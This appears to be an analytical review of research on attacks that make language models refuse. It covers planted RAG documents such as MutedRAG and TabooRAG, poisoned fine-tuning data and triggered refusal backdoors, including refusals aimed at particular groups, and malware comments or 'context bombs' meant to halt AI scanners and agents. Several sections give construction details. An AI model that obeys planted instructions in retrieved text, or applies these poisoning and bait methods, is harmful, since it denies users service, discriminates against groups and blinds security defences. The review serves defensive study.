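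The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the model inside the system. On six open models from 2023 and 2024, the attack stopped the system from answering between 28% and 73% of the questions it had previously answered, depending on the model, the retriever and the dataset. When Li and colleagues repeated the attack, each document required about 3,900 calls to a model. The resulting text is gibberish that a filter can easily detect.

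A plain instruction to ignore the other documents and refuse often worked just as well, but its success depended on the reason the model was told to give. In one setting, the model Mistral refused 82% of the time when told to say it lacked information and 21% of the time when told to cite harm.

*Machine Against the RAG* also reports that models with higher safety scores were easier to jam. That would make sense if the attack exploits a model's readiness to refuse, but the evidence is weak. The main comparison covers only three small models, one of which was a different version from the one the researchers attacked. Most of the other safety benchmarks they consulted showed no clear relation.

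### From planted requests to plausible warnings

*Hoist with His Own Petard* (Suo, Shang and colleagues, 2025) describes MutedRAG, an attack that does not need the search. The attacker plants a document that opens with the expected question, followed by an instruction to turn to a new question and then a plainly harmful request. The attacker does not need to query the target system.

On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one document, MutedRAG blocked between 65% and 97% of questions across eight models, including 79% on GPT-4. It blocked only about 25% of questions on GPT-4 in each of two other sets, NQ and MS-MARCO. Suo and colleagues emphasise that one document can block several questions if the attacker knows the retriever. In their initial groupings, this held mainly for HotpotQA, where 785 documents reached 3,724 questions. On NQ, 1,468 documents reached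 only 1,452 questions.

For MutedRAG to work, the model must first obey an instruction in a retrieved document, which it should treat only as information, and then correctly refuse the harmful request. Developers have since trained models to separate the user's instructions from text in retrieved documents, which blocks the first step.

Li and colleagues designed TabooRAG to avoid that step. Its documents give the model no instructions but present the subject of the question as dangerous or restricted, and the model's own safety training is then supposed to make it refuse. For example, if the question is which tea brands are safe, the planted notice describes investigations into contaminated tea and suggests that lists of safe brands have put people in hospital.

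The attacker prepares each document away from the target system. A language model, GPT-5.2 in the main experiments, writes about 100 words in the style of a news report, encyclopedia entry or legal notice. It builds the text around physical harm, social bias or legal risk, and adds invented details such as dates and incidents. The attacker then tests the draft in a stand-in RAG system with four other invented documents, two of which support an answer. To pass, the draft must rank among the top three documents and make the stand-in model refuse. If it fails, the writing model is given the reason and tries again, up to 20 times in each of two rounds.

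Ideas that succeed go into a library for use on later questions. Without this library, the success rate on GPT-5.2 for NQ dropped from 76.3% to 46.3%. The process takes about nine model calls per document, and the attacker sends only the finished text to the target system.

Li and colleagues tested the attack on nine models with 200 questions sampled from each of NQ, MS-MARCO and HotpotQA, planting one document per question. They compared it with five other attacks. One of these was WDoS, from the 2025 benchmark SafeRAG, which wraps an instruction to refuse in a warning about the question. The NQ results, without any screening of new documents, show how differently the attacks have aged:

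| Attack | Planted document retrieved (GPT-5.2 test) | Questions blocked on Llama-3-8B | Questions blocked on GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming | 96.3% | 63.7% | 21.5% |
| MutedRAG | 94.4% | 74.8% | 5.6% |
| WDoS | 36.1% | 40.8% | 25.0% |
| TabooRAG | 82.4% | 61.6% | 76.3% |

GPT-5.2 received MutedRAG's document for almost every question and answered most of them anyway. It received TabooRAG's document less often, but when it did, the document blocked the answer about 93% of the time. Model size alone can't explain MutedRAG's decline, because MutedRAG blocked only 8.7% of answers on Ministral-3-8B, a newer model about as large as Llama-3-8B.

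TabooRAG stopped GPT-5.2 from answering 68.5% of questions from MS-MARCO and 94.5% from HotpotQA. WDoS beat it on HotpotQA for eight of the nine models, with success rates of up to 99%. But WDoS contains an explicit instruction, and once a prompt-injection filter screened new documents, its success on HotpotQA fell to 7% or less. TabooRAG still blocked an average of 62.1% of questions across the 27 combinations of model and dataset, compared with 37.1% for the strongest rival in each combination.

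The percentages for GPT-5.2 are based on fewer questions than the sample size suggests. Li and colleagues rightly excluded any question that a model had failed to answer before the attack, since counting those would inflate the success rate. The published figures are consistent with about 108 remaining questions for NQ, 153 for MS-MARCO and 65 for HotpotQA, so the system failed on about two thirds of the HotpotQA questions without any attack. Questions that it could only just answer may be easier to block than those in a well-maintained commercial system, where the documents usually give a clear answer.

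Improving retrieval can help or hinder the attack. Adding keyword search to the target system raised the success rate on GPT-5.2 from 76.3% to 84.3% for NQ, because the attacker had written the document to match the question. Other changes to the search lowered the success rate on some datasets. On MS-MARCO, for instance, one program that re-sorts the search results reduced it from 68.5% to 54.9%.

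GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro are the newest models in these tests, and both are behind the leading models of late 2026. Extrapolating to those leading models is risky because the attacks show no consistent trend. MutedRAG stopped working as models improved, but TabooRAG worked better on GPT-5.2 than on Llama-3-8B in all three datasets. TabooRAG worked worse on DeepSeek-V4-Pro than on the older DeepSeek-V3.2, though the attacker had also used V3.2 as the stand-in for the target when tuning the documents.

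### A safety refusal or a lack of evidence?

TabooRAG's success rate counts any reply that fails to answer the question, including "I don't know", which the standard prompt in these experiments tells the model to say when the documents don't contain the answer. A planted document could therefore succeed without triggering a safety refusal, either by pushing a useful document out of the top five or by making the evidence unclear.

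Two of the paper's examples count as successes, but only the first is clearly a safety refusal. When asked who wrote a pop song, a model declined to answer, citing safety and harassment concerns. When asked about tea, a model replied that it couldn't reliably name safe brands from the documents provided, which could be caution about harm or a fair comment on the evidence. People checked 17,300 of the automatic judgments and found error rates below 1%, but this only confirms that the judge applied the definition correctly.

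In an appendix, Li and colleagues took 212 cases in which the attacked system had replied "I don't know" and reran the prompts without the instruction to use that phrase. In 206 cases (97.2%), the system then gave what they call an explicit refusal. They conclude that most of the original replies were safety refusals worded as the prompt had instructed.

The percentage makes the test look more decisive than it is. A model that lacks evidence and is no longer allowed to answer "I don't know" will probably reply that it can't answer from the documents. The judge's instructions for the main experiments count that as a refusal too, and the appendix neither gives a stricter definition for this test nor names the model. If the model was GPT-5.2, the subject of the neighbouring table, those 212 replies made up most of the roughly 250 successful attacks on it, so the attack typically produced a plain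 "I don't know" rather than a visible refusal on safety grounds.

A second experiment gives better evidence because the researchers added to the model's input every document known to contain the answer. On NQ, TabooRAG still blocked between 53% and 78% of questions, depending on the model. The rate for PoisonedRAG, an attack that plants five documents and can crowd out the honest ones, fell to between 4% and 12%. Most of TabooRAG's success therefore can't come from crowding out documents that contain the answer.

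The researchers also identified a pattern of internal activity in five of the open models that distinguishes refused requests from answered ones. TabooRAG's documents shifted this activity towards refusal in all five models, whereas MutedRAG and WDoS did so strongly only in Llama-3-8B. The shift is consistent with a safety refusal, although a document full of threats and investigations might shift the activity somewhat even when the model still answers.

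With a prompt that stressed safety, the attack's success rate rose on four of the nine models (from 61.6% to 81.0% on Llama-3-8B) and fell on the other five. This fits less well with the idea that safety training blocks the answer, because such a prompt should then make the attack stronger. The prompt also differed in other ways, so the result doesn't refute that idea, but the role of safety training may vary from model to model.

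The distinction makes no difference to someone who needs the answer, but it matters to a developer because training a model to refuse less often would not help with replies that come from doubts about the evidence.

### Whether models share their reasons for refusing

An attacker who tunes a document on a stand-in model needs it to work on the target model too. Jamming documents rarely did, blocking at most 19% of questions when moved between the six open models and at most 13% on larger or commercial models. TabooRAG's documents transferred far better. Those tuned against the small Llama-3-8B blocked 83.3% of NQ questions on GPT-5.2, and the success rate was at least 42% in all 81 pairings of stand-in and target model.

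GPT-5.2 wrote all of these documents. The attack also worked when the much smaller Qwen3-32B wrote the documents instead, with success rates from 41% to 80% across the pairings, so it doesn't seem to depend only on GPT-5.2's criteria for refusal.

Li and colleagues attribute the transfer to what they call alignment homogeneity. Developers train their models to avoid similar risks, such as physical harm, discrimination and breaches of privacy, so a document that leads one model to detect such a risk should affect the others too. To test this, the researchers checked whether the same questions get blocked on different models more often than chance would predict.

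They counted how many of the nine models each document blocked and compared the spread of these counts with the spread expected if the models were independent:

$$R = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(C)}{\sum_{m=1}^{9} p_m(1-p_m)}$$

Here $C$ is the number of models blocked on a question and $p_m$ is the overall success rate on model $m$. If the models were blocked independently, $R$ would be about 1. If every model had a success rate of 50% and all nine were always blocked together, $C$ would be either 0 or 9. Its variance would be 20.25 against an expected 2.25, so $R$ would be 9. The observed $R$, averaged over the three datasets, was 3.2, which is far above chance but also far from complete agreement.

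The same questions also tend to be blocked on models from different developers. The researchers hid the results for one model and its relatives, then ranked each question by the number of remaining models on which the document had blocked it. Given one question that was blocked on the hidden model and one that wasn't, this ranking put the blocked one higher about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the researchers made the same comparison within each dataset and model, predictions from the words in the question and document did no better than guessing.

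These figures show that some attacks work on many models and others on few, perhaps because the models share reasons for refusing. But some documents may be more convincing than others, and some questions may have weaker opposing evidence, which would make them easier to block on any model. Controlling for individual words and short phrases doesn't rule out either of these explanations. More specific evidence comes from MS-MARCO, where the mix of physical harm, social bias and legal risk in successful documents was similar across the models tested. However, the same model wrote all the documents in that comparison and chose the type of risk to suit the question, so some similarity was likely anyway.

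A more direct test would compare TabooRAG with documents that cast doubt on the evidence without mentioning danger. If those documents blocked the same questions across models to the same degree, shared safety criteria would not be needed to explain the overlap.

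## Training data that teaches a model to refuse

A language model can also learn from planted examples to refuse requests, much as the spam filter learned from planted mail. Deleting the examples afterwards doesn't undo the training.

Ordinary safety training teaches a model to refuse by pairing harmful requests with polite refusals, and a few hundred pairs can be enough. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2025) used 300 in a training set of 10,000. An attacker who wants the model to over-refuse adds pairs in the same format but with harmless questions. A filter for dangerous content misses these pairs because neither the questions nor the refusals contain any. Finding them requires checking whether each question warranted a refusal.

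### How a few examples spread

Even unpoisoned safety data causes some over-refusal. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, explain that harmful requests also contain harmless wording, and that the model learns to connect both the harmful content and the harmless wording with refusing. For example, a request for weapon-making instructions might include "step by step", which also appears in requests for recipes. The request in a poisoned pair contains only harmless wording, so the model can only learn to connect that wording with refusing.

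What the model learns then depends on what the refused questions have in common. If they cover all kinds of subjects, nothing sets them apart from other questions, and the model may start refusing everything. If they all mention one group, and other examples answer the same questions about other groups, only the group's name predicts a refusal.

Al Mamun and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why refusal is cheap to teach. They measure cost by KL divergence, which describes how far training has to move the model's probabilities for its possible answers. If a model refuses a question with probability $p$ and the attacker wants to raise this to $\alpha$, the smallest possible change is

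$$D(\alpha \,\|\, p) = \alpha \ln\frac{\alpha}{p} + (1-\alpha)\ln\frac{1-\alpha}{1-p}.$$

Raising a model's chance of refusing from 1% to 90% takes a change of about 3.8 nats, measured as KL divergence from the original model. Raising a kind of answer that the model gives once in a million times to 90% takes about 12.1 nats, and dictating the wording takes more. A model that can already refuse only has to be trained to do it more often, and the first few words of a refusal usually determine the rest.

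The argument depends on the model being at least as likely to refuse as to give the alternative answer before the attack. The paper's proposition that the extra difficulty of dictating the wording is sufficient by itself is wrong. If a model almost never refuses a certain question, teaching it a fairly common kind of answer could be easier than teaching it to refuse.

In the supporting experiment, the researchers trained Llama-2-7B on 100 prompts, once with refusals as the answers and once with answers it would not normally give. The refusals required smaller changes to the model. But refusals resemble one another, so the changes may have been smaller because the answers were repetitive rather than because the model already tended to give them.

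### Refusals that give a reason

AutoPoison is an early attack of this kind. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (Shu et al., 2023) considers an attacker who can contribute to a dataset of instructions and answers but can't see the model or control its training. The attacker takes an ordinary question, adds a command to explain why it can't answer, and gives both to another language model, GPT-3.5. The attacker then submits the original question with GPT-3.5's refusal, leaving out the command.

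The resulting refusals seem plausible only at first. When asked how aeroplanes fly, a poisoned model replied that it couldn't go into detail because this required a thorough understanding of aerodynamics. When asked for the largest US state, it replied that it lacked real-time information.

Shu and colleagues compared these refusals with a fixed sentence in which the assistant claimed to lack the capability. They measured fluency by perplexity, which is low when a language model assigns a text high probability, and coherence by the similarity in meaning between question and answer.

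| Answers in the training data | Perplexity | Coherence with the question |
|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 3.90 | 0.62 |
| AutoPoison refusals | 3.68 | 0.59 |
| Fixed refusal sentence | 8.32 | 0.04 |

A check for odd-looking text would catch the fixed sentence and miss the reasoned refusals.

The researchers poisoned between 1% and 10% of a set of 52,000 training examples and used it to train three sizes of OPT, an open model from 2022. They tested the models on questions from a different dataset, and AutoPoison's refusals carried over. The fixed sentence produced fewer successful refusals as the share of poisoned examples rose.

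Part of AutoPoison's advantage in that comparison comes from the scoring, which counted only refusals that gave a reason. A model that always replied with the fixed sentence would score zero. The poisoned models probably did give that reply some of the time. At 10% poisoning, the average coherence of the middle-sized model's replies fell from 0.67 to 0.59. If the fixed sentence has a coherence of 0.04 and other replies stay at 0.67, about one reply in eight was the fixed sentence. The evidence that AutoPoison's refusals are harder to recognise is stronger.

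### Twenty examples and a trigger

Zhang and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 on only 10 harmless questions paired with refusals. The model then refused 57.4% of safe test requests.

A second version used 20 examples in pairs. One example in each pair answered a question normally, while the other put an ordinary-sounding sentence before the same question and refused. That sentence triggers a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the trigger is present. GPT-3.5 refused 77.8% of safe requests that contained the trigger sentence.

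This is the source of the paper's claim that 20 examples made ChatGPT refuse 78% of requests. The attacker must also get the trigger into users' prompts, for instance by tampering with a template. The pairs may explain the higher rate, since they show the model exactly which words should lead to a refusal.

GPT-4o was much more resistant, refusing 2.3% of requests without a trigger and 12.5% with one. Zhang and colleagues again attribute the difference to reasoning, but OpenAI's service may also have trained the two models differently. GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, so the 78% figure is a poor guide to current commercial models.

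### Refusing one group and serving the rest

A model that refuses most requests will soon attract complaints. Al Mamun and colleagues tried to confine a model's refusals to a chosen subject or group of users, targeting men, the US Democratic Party, gamers and lawyers.

The researchers had GPT-4o write harmless questions about each target, or questions that such a person would ask, together with refusals. For men and the Democratic Party, they also wrote versions of the questions about another gender or party and paired them with helpful answers. They mixed the attack data with general instructions and genuine safety examples, then used the mixture to train a LoRA adapter, a small set of additional weights that changes how an existing model behaves. Developers often share adapters online.

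When 12% of their training data was poisoned, four open models from 2023 refused an average of 88% to 91% of questions about the four targets, and about 2% of other questions. Their scores for general helpfulness and safety stayed close to those of clean models, so a developer who ran only the usual benchmarks would see little wrong.

With only 2% of the training data poisoned, Llama 2 still refused 68% of questions about the targets, and the 2024 model Llama 3.1 refused 72%. The researchers needed even less poisoned data for a narrower target. To block only questions about the Democratic Party's healthcare policy, they poisoned 0.2% of the data, or about 20 examples in a set of 10,000. Llama 2 then refused 73% of those questions, and Llama 3.1 refused 76%.

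Further training weakened the attack without removing it. After 150 passes through 1,000 examples about cricket, a poisoned Llama 2 still refused 19% to 27% of questions, depending on the target.

### Measuring the gap

To measure how unevenly the refusals fall, Al Mamun and colleagues use the demographic parity difference. For a chatbot, it compares the share of questions answered for two groups:

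$$\Delta DP = \big|\,P(\text{answer} \mid \text{group A}) - P(\text{answer} \mid \text{group B})\,\big|$$

Suppose two groups each ask the same 100 questions, and the model answers 74 for group A and 98 for group B. The difference is 24 percentage points. If the model answered only 74 for each group, the difference would be zero, although total refusals would rise from 28 to 52. This measure of discrimination therefore can't detect a model that refuses everyone too often.

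The researchers tested three kinds of application with 1% poisoned data:

| Application | Target | Refused or rejected: target | Refused or rejected: others | Reported gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatDoctor, a medical chatbot | South Asian patients | 23% | Near 0% | 23 points |
| Nine chat tasks, such as careers and education | One ethnic group | Up to 40% | Under 10% | 38 points |
| Résumé screening | Stanford graduates | 27% | 2% | 27 points |

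ChatDoctor asks patients for their ethnicity because ethnicity can be relevant to medical advice. The researchers trained an already poisoned Llama model on 10,000 exchanges between doctors and patients. The medical training didn't remove the refusals.

In the résumé test, the model first summarised each résumé and then decided whether the candidate suited the job. The poisoned training data taught it to refuse to summarise résumés that named a particular university. Without a summary of their qualifications, the model rejected candidates who fitted the job description, but it accepted nearly all of the same résumés when they named another university. The two acceptance rates differ by 25 percentage points, not the reported 27. An employer would see an ordinary rejection and might never learn that a refusal had caused it.

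Each test used about 100 questions or résumés per group, so chance alone could move the target figures by 8 to 10 points. The gaps are too large to dismiss as noise, but the models are small and old.

### Defences that looked for the wrong thing

Al Mamun and colleagues tried several existing defences against poisoning. PEFTGuard, a classifier that inspects an adapter's weights, labelled all ten of their poisoned adapters harmless, even after they added examples of the attack to its training data. It caught every adapter they had poisoned for other purposes, such as jailbreaking.

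Another detector checks for unusual activity inside the model as the model processes a prompt. It scored between 98% and 100% on conventional backdoors and between 5% and 13% on the induced refusals. The paper reports these figures as accuracy, but the low ones are probably the share of refused prompts that the detector caught, because guessing would give about 50% on a balanced test. The detector also had an advantage on conventional backdoors, because its training data included one of the triggers used in the test. For refusals, it was trained on examples about men and tested on examples about the Democratic Party.

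A third defence discards the training examples on which the model makes the largest errors. Discarding half of the examples this way removed 48% of the poisoned ones, about as many as random removal would have. This fits the researchers' argument that a model with safety training readily produces refusals.

They also attacked federated training, in which participants train copies of a model on their own data and send only the resulting updates to a central server. One malicious participant in ten produced a refusal rate of 59% on the targets with poisoned data alone, and 66% by also changing the training objective. With two malicious participants, the shared model refused at least 95% of questions about the Democratic Party.

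The researchers then tested four defences on the server. Two (m-Krum and FreqFed) reduce the influence of updates that differ from the majority, and two (Mesas and AlignIns) try to find and discard suspicious updates. The model still refused 91% to 97% of the target questions. When the researchers measured the updates under m-Krum, the poisoned ones were closer to the previous shared model than the honest ones were, so a search for outliers was unlikely to find them.

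### Refusal backdoors that survive cleaning

A refusal backdoor is harder to discover than a blocked subject, because the model answers normally until somebody uses the trigger. Two papers from 2026 suggest that refusal backdoors are also harder to remove than other backdoors.

In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) looked for internal features shared by backdoors with different purposes, then suppressed those features while training models on poisoned data. On Qwen3-8B, this reduced the success rate of a jailbreak backdoor from 95% to 3%, and that of a backdoor giving unsafe advice for a certain country from 89% to 2%. The method worked less well on refusal backdoors. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that these may use the same internal mechanisms as legitimate refusal, which would make them hard to suppress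 without damaging the model's normal behaviour.

A separate experiment in the same paper complicates the suggested explanation. In a finished Qwen3-8B, suppressing one of the five shared features stopped the triggered refusals completely, while suppressing the others reduced them by between 0% and 68%. At least one refusal backdoor could therefore be switched off through a single feature. The explanation could still be right if suppressing that feature also stopped the model from refusing harmful requests.

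In *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) compared five ways to remove a backdoor whose trigger the defender already knows. They planted backdoors that made two small models, Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B, insult the user, insert a secret key into code or refuse. Most of the methods left the refusal backdoor working nearly 100% of the time.

Their own method, NEEDLE, treats the model's internal activity as a point in a space with many dimensions. It finds the direction in which the trigger moves that point and edits the weights so that the model can no longer move it that way. It also finds four directions associated with refusing harmful requests and tries to leave those unchanged. The conflict arises when the two overlap. Kim and colleagues measure overlap on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete):

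| Backdoor | Overlap with the four refusal directions (Gemma / Qwen) | Success after NEEDLE, Gemma | Success after NEEDLE, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a key into code | 0.19 / 0.17 | 0% | 0% |
| Insult the user | 0.40 / 0.59 | 0.5–3% | 1–2% |
| Refuse | 0.62 / 0.86 | 0–6.5% | 11.5–15.5% |

The refusal backdoor has the most overlap, and more of it remains after removal than of the other backdoors, especially on Qwen, where the overlap is greatest. (Elsewhere the paper gives this figure as 0.73, which would still be the highest.) But NEEDLE is designed to protect the refusal directions, so some of this resistance to removal comes from the method.

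Retraining can remove the backdoor more thoroughly. When Kim and colleagues trained the models on 100 harmless prompts that contained the trigger and had normal answers, the success rate fell to 0.5% in all four tests of refusal backdoors. But the rate of harmful answers then rose by 12 to 19 percentage points, compared with 2 to 9 points after NEEDLE.

This side effect would be expected if the backdoor and legitimate refusal use the same mechanisms, but it isn't specific to refusal backdoors. On Gemma, the same retraining raised the rate of harmful answers by 12 to 13 points when the backdoor only inserted a key into code. On Qwen, the rise in that case was 0.4 points, which fits that explanation better. Kim and colleagues had also given the refusal models extra training in declining harmful requests, so there was more safety behavior for the retraining to weaken.

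### What would test the explanation

Overlap between a backdoor's activity and ordinary refusal activity is weak evidence by itself that the backdoor uses the model's existing refusal mechanism. A backdoor that ends in a refusal will produce refusal-like activity even if training created a separate mechanism. Al Mamun and colleagues describe their attack as creating a "new" refusal direction, but they calculated that direction from the poisoned refusals, so it can't show whether the mechanism is new or reused.

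A better test would disable the directions behind legitimate refusals and then give the model harmless prompts with the trigger. If the backdoor depends on those directions, it should stop working, and disabling random directions to the same extent should have much less effect. Kim and colleagues ran a similar experiment on models with the insult backdoor, but they used harmful requests instead of harmless prompts with the trigger. Disabling the four refusal directions cut refusals from 95% to 18% on Gemma and from 96% to 44% on Qwen, while disabling random directions never brought the rate below 56%.

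Researchers could also plant the same backdoor in a model that has had no safety training. If it were just as persistent there, legitimate refusal could not be the cause. They also need a fairer comparison than the insult backdoor, such as a backdoor that produces an equally bland sentence that isn't a refusal. Kim and colleagues poisoned half of the training examples for the insult backdoor and one in six for the refusal backdoor, so the two differed in more than their output.

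### Who could plant the data

The papers demonstrate these attacks in experiments, and some of the routes are much more practical than others.

Publishing a poisoned adapter is probably the easiest way to carry out this attack. The attacker controls all the training, so it matters little whether the attack takes 20 examples or 1,200. Al Mamun and colleagues point out that anyone with suitable graphics processors could train an adapter and upload it. The attacker still has to persuade people to use the adapter, so it must also do something useful.

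A data supplier has less control but may reach more models. Shu and colleagues note that some crowdsourced datasets accept entries from anonymous volunteers. Poisoning 1% of the 52,000 examples in their own dataset would take 520 entries, while an attack on a narrow target might need only a few dozen. This is a realistic threat to a small team that trains on a public dataset without reading it. A team that reads all the refusals has a good chance of noticing the poisoned ones, since honest safety data may contain only a few hundred refusals.

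Customers of a fine-tuning service have the access that Zhang and colleagues used, but a customer who ran the attack would normally sabotage only their own product, because each customer receives a private copy of the model. The danger comes from a contractor or outside service that prepares a model for someone else.

One participant in federated training can do a lot of damage in a group of ten but would have far less influence in a group of thousands. A small consortium is therefore more likely to be a victim, particularly if its members joined because they can't show one another their data.

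An insider at the developer needs the least skill, because they can alter the training set directly. Few people have that access, and the developer's records may show who made the change. But colleagues who investigate the refusals may blame overcautious safety training. The developer could also order the change itself, much as a lender could fake uncertainty to turn applicants away.

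## Text planted to halt AI scanners and AI agents

Text planted in a file can work as soon as a security tool passes the file to a language model, whereas poisoned training data has no effect until somebody trains a model on it. In 2026, several malware authors put text in their files that they expected a model to refuse.

Earlier malware authors tried to persuade AI scanners that their code was clean, whereas those who plant refusal bait want the scanner to give no verdict. In *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, a study from Cisco's security group Talos, Fetterman (2026) traces the earlier practice to a 2025 script that gave an attacker remote control of a computer. Its author used a comment at the top to tell any AI reader that the script was harmless and only generated prime numbers. Over the next 15 months, at least four other actors copied the comment word for word into nine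 more scripts.

### The Python packages of June 2026

Python programmers install much of their software from PyPI, a public package index. In June 2026, the security company Socket reported a new wave of malicious packages there in *Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers*, in addition to 37 malicious package files it had covered shortly before. According to SC Media's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hades variant affects 23 PyPI package versions*, some of the new packages were genuine bioinformatics tools that the attackers had infected, and others had names slightly different from those of well-known packages.

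OSV's *Malicious code in ppkt2synergy (PyPI)* (2026), an entry in an open database of vulnerabilities, reports that one of the packages ran the attackers' code every time Python started. That code downloaded a program for running JavaScript, then used it to run a script that stole login keys and cloud credentials.

The bait was a long comment at the top of a JavaScript file from the same campaign. It contained fake system instructions and requests for help with biological and nuclear weapons, and the disguised malware began immediately below it. Socket's analysis, as Schneier quotes it, says the comment could make a weak scanner refuse, become confused about the instructions or give a verdict before reaching the malware, among other effects. Socket does not report any scanner that the comment actually stopped.

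The attackers seem to have tried other methods besides triggering refusals. According to ESET, the company StepSecurity found another text in the same broader campaign with instructions for the model to ignore the malicious code and report the package as clean.

### One file, several models

The best evidence that such bait can work comes from a test at the software security company JFrog. In *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, David Cohen (2026) used a related sample from npm, the main package index for JavaScript. The file opened with a prompt that resembled a request for classified weapons documents. Cohen gave the same file to models through chat windows, through APIs, in the coding agent Claude Code and on a local computer.

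Claude blocked the analysis in every setup. Gemini blocked it through the API, but in its chat window it identified the malware. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local copy of Qwen read to the end and flagged both the planted prompt and the malicious code.

In the blocked cases, Cohen saw the model begin to describe the suspicious code, and sometimes the bait too, before a refusal replaced the text. Cohen concludes that a separate safety layer stopped an analysis that was going well. If so, a more capable model would not have helped, because the layer would have blocked its answer too.

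Cohen does not give the model versions or say how often each test was repeated, so the results may not hold for other versions or even for a second attempt. The results also seem to conflict with *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, in which Claude Opus 4.6 dismissed inert planted text all seven times. The two studies used different bait and possibly different safeguards, which could explain the different results.

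The bait works because the scanner's software combines its own instructions and the suspicious file into one input, and a safeguard then treats the planted words as a request for forbidden help. The malware gets through only if the scanner also lets files pass when a scan fails. Cohen didn't test that step, and neither Cohen nor Socket says how many scanners work that way. If the scanner submits the whole file at once, the bait can work from anywhere in it, but an agent that reads a file in portions may stop at bait placed at the top and never load the malicious part.

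A model can also fail to give a verdict when the planted text doesn't mention weapons. Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026) describes an experiment in which the company's researchers took 100 malicious or abusive scripts and added comments claiming that the code was safe. With 1,000 comments per script, the three leading models in the test detected more of the scripts than before (68–76%, up from 61–67%). But two of the three sometimes returned garbled text or a refusal instead of the required verdict.

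Cloudflare doesn't say how often this happened. At least one of its analyses excluded replies in the wrong format. In that analysis, the detection rate reached 99% for scripts consisting mostly of comments, but this covers only the scans that produced a usable answer. The excluded scans are more relevant to an attacker who wants to prevent an answer.

### GuardBreaker and a script in October

ESET named the short comment about nuclear weapons in the script aimed at a target in Ukraine GuardBreaker. Markovic (2026) reported the discovery at the end of August in *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware*. The group behind the attack, UAC-0099, usually targets the transport and energy sectors. It has also passed targets on to Sandworm, a hacking group with links to Russian military intelligence. The script was an early stage of the attack and was meant to install a loader, a program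 that brings in further malware.

There is fairly good evidence that UAC-0099 meant the comment to halt AI scanners. The comment has no function in the code, and in other recent attacks the group checked whether the victim's computer was running well-known analysis tools. ESET infers that the group expected the target's defences to include an AI system, but it doesn't identify such a system or report a scan that the comment stopped. Ukraine's computer emergency team had already described the group's chain of malware in July, so defenders didn't depend on an AI scanner to learn about it.

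Fetterman reports the only success rate for a larger collection of samples. Talos gathered 84 samples from four malware families between January 2025 and July 2026, all containing text meant to influence AI analysis. The best techniques changed the result in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs. That figure includes attempts to persuade the model that a file is harmless, so it is not a refusal rate.

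Fetterman also argues that defenders can always detect planted text because it has to be in plain text. Three weeks later, *Why Is This Fingerprinting Script Creating Bioweapons?* (veritas, 2026) described a script that makes detection harder. Websites use fingerprinting scripts to recognise a visitor's browser, for example by small differences in how it draws graphics. This script's function names referred to poisons and overdoses. It also contained a long text in invisible Unicode characters, which a reader can decode by subtracting a fixed number from each character's code. Part of that text concerned subjects that are politically sensitive in China, probably to stop Chinese models.

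veritas asked OpenAI's Astra to make the script readable and explained that the misleading names were probably there to prevent AI analysis. Astra refused anyway, and an attempt with OpenAI's Daybreak Blue option also failed. The Chinese model GLM-5.3 did the job, despite the political bait.

A scanner that deletes comments before analysis would leave all of this bait in place, because function names and text strings are part of the code. Fetterman is right that the hidden text leaves traces, since a search for invisible characters would find it easily, but the defender has to know which kind of disguise to look for.

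### Decoys that stop an attacker's agent

Defenders can plant refusal bait too. In July 2026 the security company Tracebit published an experiment with what it calls context bombs, short texts that stop an attacker's AI agent by triggering the safeguards of the model behind it. Tracebit puts these texts in canaries, decoys such as fake passwords that raise an alert when anyone reads them.

The company wanted more than an alert because agents work so quickly. Cox (2026) reports in *Context bombs* that the best models in the company's previous experiment took a critical action within 14 minutes on average. The canaries gave defenders only about eight minutes' warning.

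For the new experiment, *Context Bombs* (2026), Tracebit built an account on Amazon's cloud service AWS with about 300 resources and enough deliberate mistakes in its settings to allow ten different attacks. The researchers gave each agent login keys with few privileges, told it to act as an authorised attacker and asked it to do as much as it could without destroying anything. The account contained no decoys in the baseline runs and, in the others, one decoy secret with a context bomb inside.

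Tracebit needed many attempts to find texts that worked. Texts that made a model refuse when they were almost the whole prompt usually failed in the middle of an attack, when the agent had already collected tens of thousands of tokens of other material. Tracebit therefore tested candidates in a smaller simulated account and kept the ones that still stopped the agents. References to dangerous biology worked best on Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while politically sensitive subjects, written in Chinese, worked best on the three Chinese models.

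The researchers scored 152 runs:

| Model | Measure | No decoy | Decoy with context bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all five | Full administrator access | 57% | 5% |
| Average of all five | Administrator access and a lasting foothold | 36% | 1% |
| Average of all five | At least one attack completed | 91% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Full administrator access | 93% | 0% |
| GLM 5.2 | Full administrator access | 64% | 6% |
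| Gemini 3.1 Pro | At least one attack completed | 90% | 0% |
| DeepSeek 4 Pro | At least one attack completed | 100% | 13% |
| Kimi K2.6 | At least one attack completed | 80% | 22% |

The effect is too large to be due to chance, but the 0% success rates are less certain than they look. If the runs were split evenly, each model had about 15 per condition. An agent with a true success rate of 18% would still fail all 15 about 5% of the time.

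The baseline also had no decoy, so some of the drop could come from the decoy itself rather than the text in it, for instance if an agent wasted time on the decoy or became suspicious. This probably explains only a small part of the drop, since agents in the previous experiment did serious damage despite ordinary canaries. A third set of runs, with harmless text in the decoy, would show how much of the drop comes from the decoy itself.

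Tracebit sells canaries and now offers context bombs as an option in its product, so it has an interest in the result. However, it has published the texts, so other researchers can repeat the test. Tracebit did not test OpenAI's models or any model altered to remove its refusals. It also could not test Anthropic's more advanced model Fable, because the model's safeguards blocked the experiment.

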